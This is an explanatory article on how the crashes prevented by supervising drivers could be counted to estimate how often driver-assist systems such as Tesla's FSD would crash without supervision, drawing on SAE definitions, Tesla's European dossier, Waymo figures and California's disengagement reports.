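# Counting the crashes a supervising driver prevents: how far driver-assist systems are from driving without supervision

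## Driver assistance, full automation and takeovers: the terms needed

A driver-assist system steers a car and controls its speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and corrects the system's mistakes. If the car drifts towards the kerb or fails to slow for a queue, the driver steers or brakes, and usually nobody outside the car learns that anything went wrong. Some companies want to remove the driver, and a few have begun to do so. To do that safely, they need to know how often the system would crash without supervision. The crash records of supervised cars don't show this directly, because drivers prevent some of the crashes.

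The counterfactual intervention rate is an attempt to account for those missing crashes. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened if things had gone differently. An analyst estimates how many driver takeovers prevented a crash and divides that number by the miles the system drove. Adding the rate of crashes that did happen gives an estimate of how often the system would crash without a supervising driver. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how many takeovers prevented a crash.

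### What the driver does while the system drives

Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary from the engineering association SAE International, divides the task into steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing a destination or route.

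A modern driver-assist system does much of this. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses eight cameras to keep its lane, change lanes, merge onto highways, respond to traffic lights, drive through roundabouts and turn at junctions, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company assembled to win approval in Europe. The driver still has to supervise, which SAE defines as monitoring the system, responding when it acts inappropriately, and performing whatever part of the driving task it leaves undone. In a chart for the general public, SAE International (2021) says the person in the seat must supervise constantly and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. A driver who looks at a phone instead is still responsible for supervising.

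Tesla enforces this duty with a cabin camera and a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel. Warnings escalate if the driver seems inattentive. After prolonged inattention, the car displays "Take Over Immediately" and slows to a stop if the driver still does nothing.

SAE gives the example of a supervising driver who notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead in a curve, and brakes. Here is how that might happen, with invented figures. A car with its assist system on follows a van round a bend at 45 mph (about 20 metres a second), 40 metres behind it. The van's driver sees a queue and brakes. One second later the gap is 38 metres and the car has not slowed. Its driver has noticed the brake lights and is waiting for the system to react. At two seconds the gap is 32 metres, the car is still doing 45 mph, and the driver brakes firmly, which switches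 the system off. The van stops at five seconds, and the car stops a second later, 10 metres behind it. When the queue moves, the driver switches the system back on.

Whether the driver prevented a crash depends on what the system would have done without the takeover. If the system had never reacted, the car would have hit the van about four and a half seconds after the van began to brake, with a difference in speed of roughly 40 mph. If it had begun braking one second after the driver did, and just as firmly, the car would still have hit the van, at about 22 mph. If it had braked one second after the driver but close to the limit of the tyres, the car would have stopped about 5 metres short, and the takeover would not have prevented a crash. The driver would experience the same takeover in all three cases.

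A driver may have to take over even when nothing in the car has broken. SAE uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, not for brief lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a driver-assist system. Such a system can recognise and respond to only some events, and the driver has to handle the rest.

### Takeovers, realised crashes and prevented crashes

A takeover happens when the human supervisor takes control from the driving system. Regulators and companies often call it a disengagement or an intervention. Usually the driver starts it, as in the example, but the system can too. SAE describes a lane-steering feature that shows a warning and switches itself off when a camera fails, so the driver must steer at once. Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger. Drivers also take over because the car is about to miss an exit, is moving too slowly at a junction, or is passing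 a parking space they want.

A realised crash is a crash that happened, including one where the driver took over but braked too late. US federal rules require companies to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so switching the system off just before impact does not take the crash out of the record. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) likewise counted the automation as in operation when a human supervisor switched it off to make a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre and the car crashed anyway.

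A prevented crash is one that would have happened if the supervising driver had not taken over. Police reports, insurance claims and federal filings don't include prevented crashes. The car's logs may show the seconds before the takeover and what the driver did next, but not what would have happened without the takeover, so anyone who wants to count prevented crashes has to reconstruct it.

In words, the measure is the number of prevented crashes per mile, added to the number of realised crashes per mile:

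unsupervised crash rate ≈ (realised crashes + prevented crashes) ÷ miles driven by the system

The counterfactual intervention rate is the number of takeovers that prevented a crash per mile driven by the system. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles with its assist system on. Drivers take over 50,000 times, the cars crash twice, and an analyst concludes that 18 of the takeovers prevented a crash. The counterfactual intervention rate is 1.8 per million miles and the realised rate is 0.2. Adding them gives an estimate of 2 crashes per million miles for the system alone, ten times the recorded rate. The other 49,982 takeovers are left out of the sum, so the estimate depends heavily on sorting takeovers correctly.

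The formula counts only the miles the system drove, not those the owner drove by hand. It must also use the same definition of "crash" for realised and prevented crashes. If the realised crashes are only those severe enough to set off an airbag, the prevented crashes should not include a scrape in a car park. The formula is still approximate, partly because drivers sometimes cause a crash by taking over unnecessarily, and a car driving without supervision would avoid that crash.

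### SAE levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation wherever a human could reasonably drive). The levels differ mainly in who does which part of the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) changed the short labels in September 2026. Level 2 is now driver support for steering and speed with "continual driver supervision necessary", and level 4 is automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these labels are not the definitions. The definitions rest on three further terms, which the 2021 edition explains at length.

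The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker designed the system to work, including the roads, area, speeds, weather and time of day. It can be very narrow, as in one of SAE's examples, a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been level 4 vehicles for decades because almost nothing can go wrong in their domain. A crash rate therefore describes a system in a particular domain, and a low rate on quiet suburban streets is weak evidence that the system would be safe in snow or in a city centre at night.

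Fallback is the response, by a human or the system, when the system can no longer perform its driving task because of a malfunction or because the car is leaving its operational design domain. A human may take over and keep driving. Otherwise the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, the car may pull off the road and park, or only stop in its lane.

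| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road and responding | Driver, with partial help from the system | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | A person who must respond when alerted | System |
| Person in the driver's seat | Must supervise at all times | May stop supervising, but must be ready to drive | Is a passenger, and may be asleep or absent |

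At level 2 the driver is not guaranteed a warning, so the driver in the example was responsible for noticing that the car was not slowing.

At Level 3 the system takes over that half too, so it does the whole driving task within its domain. When it cannot continue, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. SAE gives the example of a system for motorway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene and hands over to a human, who drives around the wreckage. This changes what a takeover is, because the person responds to an alert (or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre) and has no duty to catch mistakes the system doesn't flag.

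At level 4 the system also handles the fallback. SAE's example is a driverless car in a city centre that malfunctions, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The design may let a human take over but cannot rely on it. A level 3 system that can reach a minimal risk condition only sometimes, for example by pulling onto the shoulder where there is one, remains level 3 because it needs a person the rest of the time. Tesla's FSD slows to a stop when the driver stops supervising, but that does not make it level 4, because a level 4 car needs no supervision.

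A system's SAE level reflects what its maker designed it to do, and SAE holds that outsiders could not determine the level with any practical set of tests.

### Tesla and Waymo in December 2026

Tesla classifies FSD as a level 2 product. The company has been developing it since 2020 and offers it in the United States, China, Canada, Mexico, South Korea and a few other markets. Tesla says owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with it. The owners supervise the system themselves, and Tesla instructs and monitors them but does not employ them. Tesla publishes crash rates for this driving and attributes the low figures partly to the driver's ability to take over.

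Tesla's robotaxis are a separate, far smaller operation. They began carrying passengers in June 2025, with ten to twelve Model Y cars and human supervisors. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, a count from a crowd-sourced tracker. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which runs in Austin and Dallas and is due to start in Miami on December 10. Tesla announced the 10 million miles on December 2, 2026, without saying whether the total includes miles with a supervisor on board, which are a different kind of evidence from unsupervised miles. Even if every mile was driverless, the total is about one 650th of what owners have driven with FSD.

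Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, instead designed for level 4 from early on and used supervision as a stage of testing, with trained operators in the driver's seat. SAE states that such a car does not drop to level 2 because a test driver is watching it. Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads had taken ten years, and the next 10 million only one. Teoh and colleagues report that even in 2020 its cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix with no human driver on board, so nearly all of those 20 million miles were presumably supervised.

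Waymo then removed the human operators from its cars, one city at a time. Its robotaxi service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In 2024 its cars drove about 39 million miles across those three cities with nobody at the wheel, and by August 2026 its total of autonomous miles had passed 200 million, as Kothari notes.

Tesla has far more supervised miles than Waymo, and they come from ordinary drivers, who vary in skill and attention. Waymo's supervised miles came from a smaller group of people whose job was to watch the car. But Waymo's cars later drove without them, so analysts also have a record of the crashes that happen when no one is there to prevent them. No such record exists for a driver-assist system that is still supervised.

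## Why the crashes that happen are not enough while a driver supervises

A low crash rate in supervised driving may mean that the system seldom makes a dangerous mistake, or that it makes many and the driver corrects nearly all of them. More miles make the crash rate more precise but don't show which explanation is right.

### How different systems produce the same crash rate

Call the unsupervised crash rate u. The supervising driver prevents some share of those crashes, the catch rate c, and the remaining share, 1 − c, happens anyway. Let q be the rate of crashes that drivers cause by taking over needlessly, for example by braking hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind. Then

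realised rate = u(1 − c) + q

Suppose for now that q is zero, and compare two invented systems. The first would crash every 20,000 miles on its own, or 50 times per million miles. Its drivers catch 99% of those crashes, so 0.5 per million miles still happen. The second would crash every 200,000 miles on its own, or 5 times per million. Its drivers catch only 90%, so again 0.5 per million happen. Both makers could truthfully advertise one crash per 2 million miles. If both then removed the drivers, the first fleet would crash ten times as often as the second.

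The fleets differ in how many crashes drivers prevent per million miles, 49.5 in the first and 4.5 in the second. Adding the 0.5 that happened in each fleet gives the unsupervised rates, 50 and 5. If drivers also cause crashes (q is not zero), the sum is u + q, which overstates the unsupervised rate u by q.

An analyst who knew the catch rate could skip the takeovers and rearrange the formula:

u = (realised rate − q) ÷ (1 − c)

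Estimating the unsupervised crash rate from the realised one works badly when drivers are good at supervising, because the result then depends on differences of less than one percentage point in the catch rate, c. With a realised rate of 0.5 crashes per million miles, a catch rate of 99% implies 50 unsupervised crashes per million miles, and a catch rate of 99.9% implies 500. It is hard to estimate c that precisely, and the crash record does not help.

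Trends in the realised rate have the same problem. Suppose the first system's unsupervised rate halves to 25 crashes per million miles. Drivers notice the improvement, relax a little, and catch 97% of the crashes instead of 99%. The realised rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the software has improved. A stricter cabin camera could cut the realised rate without changing how the car drives.

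The catch rate cannot be below zero, so u is at least the realised crash rate minus q. A high crash rate under supervision is therefore strong evidence against a system, but a low one is only weak evidence in its favour.

### Takeovers that nobody had to make

Daniel Reeves extended the argument in the rules of a prediction market, Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025). Traders bet on the answer, so the market's author has to define in advance what counts as a yes. Tesla's first robotaxi passengers rode in cars with an empty driver's seat and an employee in the passenger seat, and Reeves had to decide whether that was supervision.

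Reeves tentatively said that a car was not at Level 4 if an employee had to watch the road throughout with a finger on a kill switch or emergency brake, even if the employee never used it. Level 4 required no "counterfactual disengagements" as well as no actual ones. In Reeves's example, a robotaxi that would run over a child who dashed into the road needs someone with a brake, even if no child runs out before the market closes.

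A log can miss a rare hazard entirely. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car in the fleet once every 2 million miles, and the system would hit the child every time. If the fleet drives 500,000 miles, the chance that no child runs out is about 78%. The log would then contain no crash or takeover from this hazard, so the hazard's realised rate and counterfactual intervention rate would both be zero. It would still add 0.5 crashes per million miles to the system's true unsupervised rate.

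The counterfactual intervention rate covers only takeovers that occurred. Reeves's test also covers takeovers that a driver would have had to make in situations the fleet never encountered, which no log records. An analyst can look for these only by creating the situation on a test track or in a simulator, or by waiting until the fleet has driven far enough to encounter it. A fleet's record of prevented crashes is therefore a sample, and it provides the least information about rare hazards.

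Any system will fail in some situation, so "no counterfactual disengagements", taken literally, would rule out every car ever built. Reeves's working standard was instead a rate. The rules assume human-level safety as the minimum for level 4, and Reeves wrote in February 2026 that a supervised car must go hundreds of thousands of miles between real-time takeovers before there is much evidence that it meets that minimum.

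A second part of the argument is weaker. Reeves presumed that a company with a backup driver on board still needs one, even if the driver never acts, but a company might also keep a driver to satisfy a regulator or out of caution. Reeves accepted in December 2025 that a monitor's presence alone does not show that the car needs supervision, and later distinguished a button that brakes the car at once from one that tells it to stop when it safely can. With the second button, the car is still handling its own safety.

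Reeves also used the floor described above. If Tesla's robotaxis were crashing much more often than human drivers even with monitors on board, the details of the kill switch would hardly matter. Fortune (2026) reported that the Austin fleet had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles.

### Tesla's crash rates and what they imply

Tesla's main statistic for FSD is miles per major collision, meaning a collision that sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. When owners passed 10 billion miles with FSD in 2026, the figure was 5.3 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

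Tesla compares FSD's rate of major collisions with two main baselines. The first is the average US driver, who has one per 660,000 miles by Tesla's count, which makes FSD look eight times safer. The second is Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives July 2026 figures of 5.5 million miles per major collision for FSD and 2.2 million for these cars, a ratio of 2.5. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one per 855,000 miles for older Teslas without those features.

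The US average is the less reliable comparison. Tesla says on its safety page that it calculated this average by dividing the miles driven by all US vehicles by an estimate of the vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger car needed a tow. Many of these crashes don't set off an airbag. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid one.

In the European approval dossier, Tesla gives North American collision rates for January to October 2025, split by type of road, for FSD on its newer hardware and for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It summarises each comparison as an incidence rate ratio, the FSD rate divided by the manual rate, so 0.55 means 45% fewer collisions per mile with FSD.

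The formula gives a threshold catch rate for each ratio. If q is zero, the system alone would match manual driving when the catch rate equals one minus the ratio. If drivers catch more than that, the system alone would be worse than a person driving the same kind of car.

| Road type | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual with active safety features | Ratio | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
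| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 | 69% |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Local access (residential streets) | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 40% |

Across all four road types, supervised FSD cars had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, about half the roughly 750 that manually driven Teslas would have had on the same mix of roads. The reduction looks larger, 61%, if road type is ignored, because owners use FSD more on highways, where everyone crashes less.

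So the dossier is compatible with unsupervised FSD being safer than manual driving, but only if supervising drivers prevent less than about half of its major collisions. Compared with the US average, the threshold is nearer 88%. Nobody outside Tesla knows the true catch rate. It may be lower than one would first guess, because Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault, and a supervising driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The catch rate is presumably much higher for collisions that FSD itself would cause.

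Newer figures are no easier to interpret. In European data up to July 2026, the Chinese report gives no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres of highway driving with FSD and six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres on other roads. At the rate in Tesla's dossier for manual highway driving in Europe, about three major collisions would be expected over that highway distance. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that North American collisions have been growing faster than miles. It counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway with Tesla's driver assistance in January to September 2026, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Off-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. Harder roads would raise u and less careful drivers would lower c, and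 either change would raise the realised rate.

### What the dossier reports about takeovers

Tesla's Study 5, the collision study in the dossier, reports that FSD's collision rates fell from 2024 to 2025 while drivers took over less often, and concludes that the system is becoming safer and more reliable. The argument is sensible, because if crashes and takeovers both fall, the system has probably improved. Inattentive drivers alone would produce fewer takeovers and more crashes. Tesla refers the reader to Study 4 for the disengagement rates, but the published Study 4 covers signs of driver fatigue on highways and does not include them.

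The fall in collisions is also less uniform than the summary suggests. Major collisions per mile fell by about 40% on each of the three non-highway road types, but only the fall on urban collectors, from 0.67 to 0.38 per million miles, was statistically significant. On highways the rate rose by 17%, but this rise was not statistically significant.

Study 6 covers Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe, which trained operators supervised. The dossier's summary gives 793,000 miles across eight countries without a collision "due to FSD performance", while the study itself gives 993,940 miles. Tesla reports the miles and the collisions but not how often the operators took over.

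A record of zero crashes is less informative here than it sounds. A fleet that had major and minor collisions at the same rate as Tesla's North American customers using FSD would have about a 50% chance of driving 793,000 miles without one. Even the hypothetical system that would crash every 20,000 miles without supervision could produce this record. Operators would have about 40 crashes to prevent over that distance, and if they caught 99% of them, they would be expected to miss 0.4 and would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing without a crash. Tesla's operators also had no collisions while driving nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe to collect training data.

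Study 7 is the only one in the dossier that counts takeovers, though it reports them as failed tests. From June to November 2025, Tesla's safety drivers repeatedly drove one route in each of six cities: Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and had not trained FSD on them. Each traffic light, roundabout, crossing or similar feature was one test. FSD failed a test if the safety driver judged a takeover necessary for safety or to avoid breaking a traffic law.

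FSD failed 2,267 of 233,021 tests, just under 1%. For estimating crashes per mile, the distance driven matters more than the pass rate Tesla emphasises. The listed runs total about 22,900 kilometres (14,200 miles), or about one failed test every six miles. One takeover at a junction could fail several tests, so the number of takeovers is smaller. Traffic lights alone account for 846 failures, about one every 17 miles. Tesla left out takeovers that happened outside the predefined tests.

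Few of these failures would have ended in a crash. Some of the lowest pass rates were for keeping out of bus lanes and stopping at stop signs, where a mistake often breaks the law without causing a collision. Tesla reports a "safety-critical" pass rate of 100% for every type of test, but it doesn't describe what the car would have done without each takeover, so a reader cannot tell how many of the failures, if any, were prevented crashes. If one in a thousand failures was a prevented crash, the rate of prevented crashes on these routes would be about 160 per million miles. Even if none was, 14,200 miles would be too few to show that the rate is low.

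Tesla also offers evidence that does not depend on crashes, such as how often automatic emergency braking comes on. On North American highways it came on 31 times per million miles with FSD and 119 times with manual driving. These events are far more common than crashes, so the rates are precise. But a supervising driver also prevents some of them by braking before the emergency system would. Tesla says its European operators intervene as little as possible, so that their figures show FSD's "true performance". On European local roads their cars needed emergency braking 683 times per million miles, about the same as manually driven cars, but this rate is based on only 54,000 miles. On the other road types they needed it much less often.

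Tesla has the material for a better estimate. A Reuters investigation in May 2026, which Carrier Management (2026) republished, describes a "trauma team" at the company that reviews near misses. According to TechSpot, former staff who labelled training video told Reuters that the clips often showed drivers intervening at the last second. Their accounts establish that such takeovers happen, but they don't provide a rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how it selected the clips or how many miles they came from. InsideEVs had already asked, after Tesla's safety report for early 2025, how many times drivers had to take over to avoid a hazard.

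### Koopman's criticisms

Tesla published a new version of its FSD safety report in November 2025. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that nobody could learn anything useful about FSD's practical safety from the report.

Koopman first objects to the baseline, the average US car, which is more than 12 years old and lacks equipment that every new car now has. Owners need to know whether FSD is safer on than off, and on that comparison the advantage in Tesla's highway figures shrinks from 5.9 times to 1.8 times. Koopman adds that owners probably choose easier miles for FSD, and that people who pay for it may drive more carefully and on better roads.

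Other complaints concern which crashes Tesla counts. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards an oncoming lane, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car spins and hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. The shorter window therefore leaves out some crashes that drivers took over too late to prevent and some that the takeovers caused. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data, because the impact destroyed the equipment that would have sent it.

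Tesla's earlier statistics also call for caution. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines changes that Tesla made in January 2023 to its past figures for Autopilot, its older driver-assist system. The revised Autopilot crash rates for individual quarters ranged from 11% lower to 13% higher than the original rates. Tesla also combined manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. Most drivers leave those features on, so the combined rate should have been close to the rate with them. Instead, it was close to the higher rate without them, and Goodall could not explain this from the public data.

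Tesla's dossier addresses part of Koopman's critique by separating four types of road and comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features. Its lane-change study includes only cars whose owners have enabled FSD. On highways, those cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million FSD lane changes and 528 in 106 million manual ones. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are associations rather than proof of cause.

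Nearly all of these objections concern how well Tesla has measured the realised crash rate and the human rate it is compared with. Better data could answer them and still leave the unsupervised crash rate unknown. The exception is Koopman's comparison with Waymo. Waymo claims 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, and Koopman notes that a Tesla has a person who is supposed to supervise while a Waymo does not. In the formula, Waymo's figure is an estimate of u, and Tesla's is an estimate of u(1 − c) + q.

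Federal data omit both the crashes that drivers prevent and the miles that cars drive. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the US road safety regulator to collect mileage and reports of some incidents without a crash, including those with school buses, pedestrians and cyclists (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Their list does not include takeovers.

### When the joint crash rate is the right measure

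Tesla has a good reply to much of this. The dossier asks regulators to approve a level 2 product, which always has a driver. Regulators therefore need to know whether people are safer on roads where drivers supervise FSD than on roads where they drive by hand, and the joint crash rate measures this directly. A pedestrian benefits equally whether the driver or the software prevents a crash. Tesla argues that judging FSD only on its manoeuvres would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design", because its safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" and the technology is there "to augment, rather than replace, human oversight".

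On that view, the two invented systems with one crash per 2 million miles are equally good products, and a regulator would be wrong to prefer the second because its software is better. If Tesla's comparison with manual driving holds up, supervised FSD prevents crashes, however well or badly FSD would drive without supervision.

If safety comes from the driver and the system together, their joint crash rate cannot show that the system is ready to drive without supervision. Tesla's leaders have sometimes claimed more than that rate can support. The senators' letter recounts that after the Austin robotaxi launch, Tesla's chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human. Electrek notes that in January 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving. Those miles may help train the software, but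 because they are supervised, their crash rate would still reflect the driver and the system together.

Even a regulator concerned only with supervised driving has a reason to ask for the unsupervised rate. Suppose drivers in both invented fleets become slightly less attentive, and the catch rate drops by one percentage point. In the fleet whose system would crash every 20,000 miles, the catch rate falls from 99% to 98%, and crashes double from 0.5 to 1 per million miles. In the other fleet, it falls from 90% to 89%, and crashes rise by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.55 per million miles.

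## Deciding which takeovers to count

Drivers take over far more often than they prevent crashes, so an analyst has to decide which takeovers to count. Companies, regulators and owners have used different criteria, so published counts for similar cars can differ by a factor of ten or more. A company can also improve its own figure by changing its criteria, without changing how its cars drive.

### Four categories, from every takeover to prevented contacts

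Suppose a driver takes over four times in one afternoon: to pull into a filling station, because the car reports a camera failure while on an empty road, because it is about to roll through a red light with nobody near the junction, and because it starts to turn left across the path of a cyclist. The table shows how many of the four count under each common definition.

| Category | What it includes | What it leaves out | Count for this drive |
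|---|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | Any moment when the driver takes control | Usually, corrections that leave the system on, such as a tap on the accelerator | 4 |
| Required for safety | Faults the technology detects, and moments when the driver must take control at once for safety | Convenience, comfort and choice of route | 3 |
| Judged critical | Driving that the person reporting it considers unsafe, often including serious breaches of traffic law | Faults that led to no unsafe driving | 2 |
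| Prevented a contact | Takeovers without which the car would have hit something or been hit | Near misses, and illegal manoeuvres that endangered nobody at the time | 1 |

Only the last category belongs in the formula for the unsupervised crash rate, and the analyst must still leave out contacts milder than the actual crashes in the sum.

The broader categories are still useful because prevented contacts are rare. If a system tries to run one red light every 10,000 miles, and cross traffic is in the way one time in 50, that fault alone would cause two crashes per million miles without supervision. Over 100,000 miles, drivers would stop the car at about ten red lights, but there is an 82% chance that none of those takeovers would have prevented a contact. An analyst who counted only prevented contacts would probably estimate the risk as zero. Multiplying all ten takeovers by one in 50 would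 give the correct rate, provided that fraction was accurate.

The categories also overlap more than the table suggests. The driver who pulled into the filling station and the system may both have missed a pedestrian at the entrance. The driver would then record a takeover for convenience, although it prevented a contact. An analyst who keeps only the takeovers that drivers labelled critical will miss such cases, so it is safer to start with every takeover and discard the harmless ones after examining what the car was about to do.

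Waymo's 2016 figures show how much the count depends on which takeovers are included. Its test cars drove 635,868 miles on California's public roads that year, mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View, according to its report to the state. Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, according to Harris in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, but the company reported 124 of those takeovers to the state, or one every 5,100 miles. Waymo simulated what the car would have done and calculated that nine of the 124 would have ended with the car hitting an obstacle or another road user, or one every 71,000 miles.

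If "many thousands" meant 5,000 takeovers in California, the rate was about 7,900 per million miles. Waymo reported 195 of these takeovers per million miles and classed 14 per million miles as contacts the driver prevented. The highest rate is more than 500 times the lowest.

### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California was the main public source of takeover counts. The state legislature allowed companies to test automated cars on public roads in 2012, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its testing rules in 2014. Companies with a testing permit had to report their disengagements every year.

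California's legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than the everyday meaning. In 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, counted a deactivation when the technology had detected a failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". Companies had to report the type of road, who or what had started the disengagement, the cause in plain language, and each car's monthly mileage.

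The rule did not explain how a company should determine whether safety had required a takeover. The company could ask the driver, have an engineer review the log, or simulate the next few seconds without the takeover, and each method would produce a different count.

Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016. Waymo drove over 95% of the miles but reported less than 5% of the disengagements. Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles, about one every 0.7 miles. Tesla reported 182 in 550 miles, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. It had reported none for 2015.

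Harris points out that these figures don't mean a Waymo car is thousands of times safer than a Bosch one, because each company counted takeovers differently. The companies also used their permits for different purposes. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise had large general testing programmes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suggested that some of the others were occasionally taking a car out to collect data for a particular project.

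Waymo's method was a reasonable reading of the rule. If the simulated car did nothing unsafe after the takeover, safety had not required the driver to act. But the method made the count depend on a simulator that outsiders could not check. Walker Smith also wanted to know whether, in the disengagements that the system began, the car could have reached a minimal risk condition by itself, for example by pulling over. A handover can show that the car needs a person on board even if it would not have ended in a contact.

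The disengagement reports were better for following one company over time than for comparing companies. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. Definitions alone can't explain such a large drop, though a company could also lower its rate by choosing easier roads.

Journalists and investors still compare companies anyway. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving*, compared Waymo's 17,311 miles between interventions in 2023 with 724 highway miles for Tesla's FSD. Waymo's staff decided which takeovers to count for the first figure, and Tesla owners decided for the second.

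### Why the DMV dropped the reports

The California DMV adopted regulations on April 28, 2026 that ended disengagement reporting. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department removed the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that test drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate any failure, and that of the measures under discussion, disengagements were the least directly connected with safety. They opposed expanding the reports and asked for a narrower measure based on system failures. The department had accepted that request by December 2025, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

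In its explanation, the DMV describes the old rule as requiring companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the legal text covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, they were reporting more than they had to, and the DMV could have tightened the definition or told them how to apply it.

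Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, had defended the reports when the state was preparing to allow driverless cars in 2018. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the group argued that the reports, like crash reports, let people outside the industry see how far the technology had come. It also argued that they showed the cars still needed a human driver.

The DMV was right that the totals could not be used to rank companies, but its claim that the reports gave no meaningful insight is less convincing. Waymo's count of nine prevented contacts in 2016 is close to the number needed to calculate the counterfactual intervention rate, and Waymo published it alongside its disengagements even though the rule did not require it. A better reform would have been to require every company to report that count using a common method.

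### What companies report now

The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking as the events companies must report instead of disengagements. The new rules also require monthly mileage and crash reports in the federal format.

For cars with a test driver, a company must report each time the driver took over in response to a system failure. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a June hearing, defines a system failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system or another part of the vehicle that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". This includes cases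 where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". The company files these reports monthly, with the time, coordinates and cause of each takeover.

Hard braking counts if a car in autonomous mode, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while doing so. That braking rate is roughly half of what good tyres can manage on a dry road. The DMV narrowed an earlier draft so that companies would not have to report sensible, cautious braking. The measure is mainly useful for finding cars that brake when they shouldn't. The Assembly's paper cites research in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

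An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV had previously learned of these stops only from social media and news reports.

None of these categories clearly covers a crash that a test driver prevents after the system makes a bad decision with nothing broken. For example, a test car waiting to turn left misjudges the speed of an oncoming motorcycle and pulls out, although its sensors and software are working normally. The test driver brakes, the motorcycle passes, and a few seconds later the driver switches the system back on and it completes the turn.

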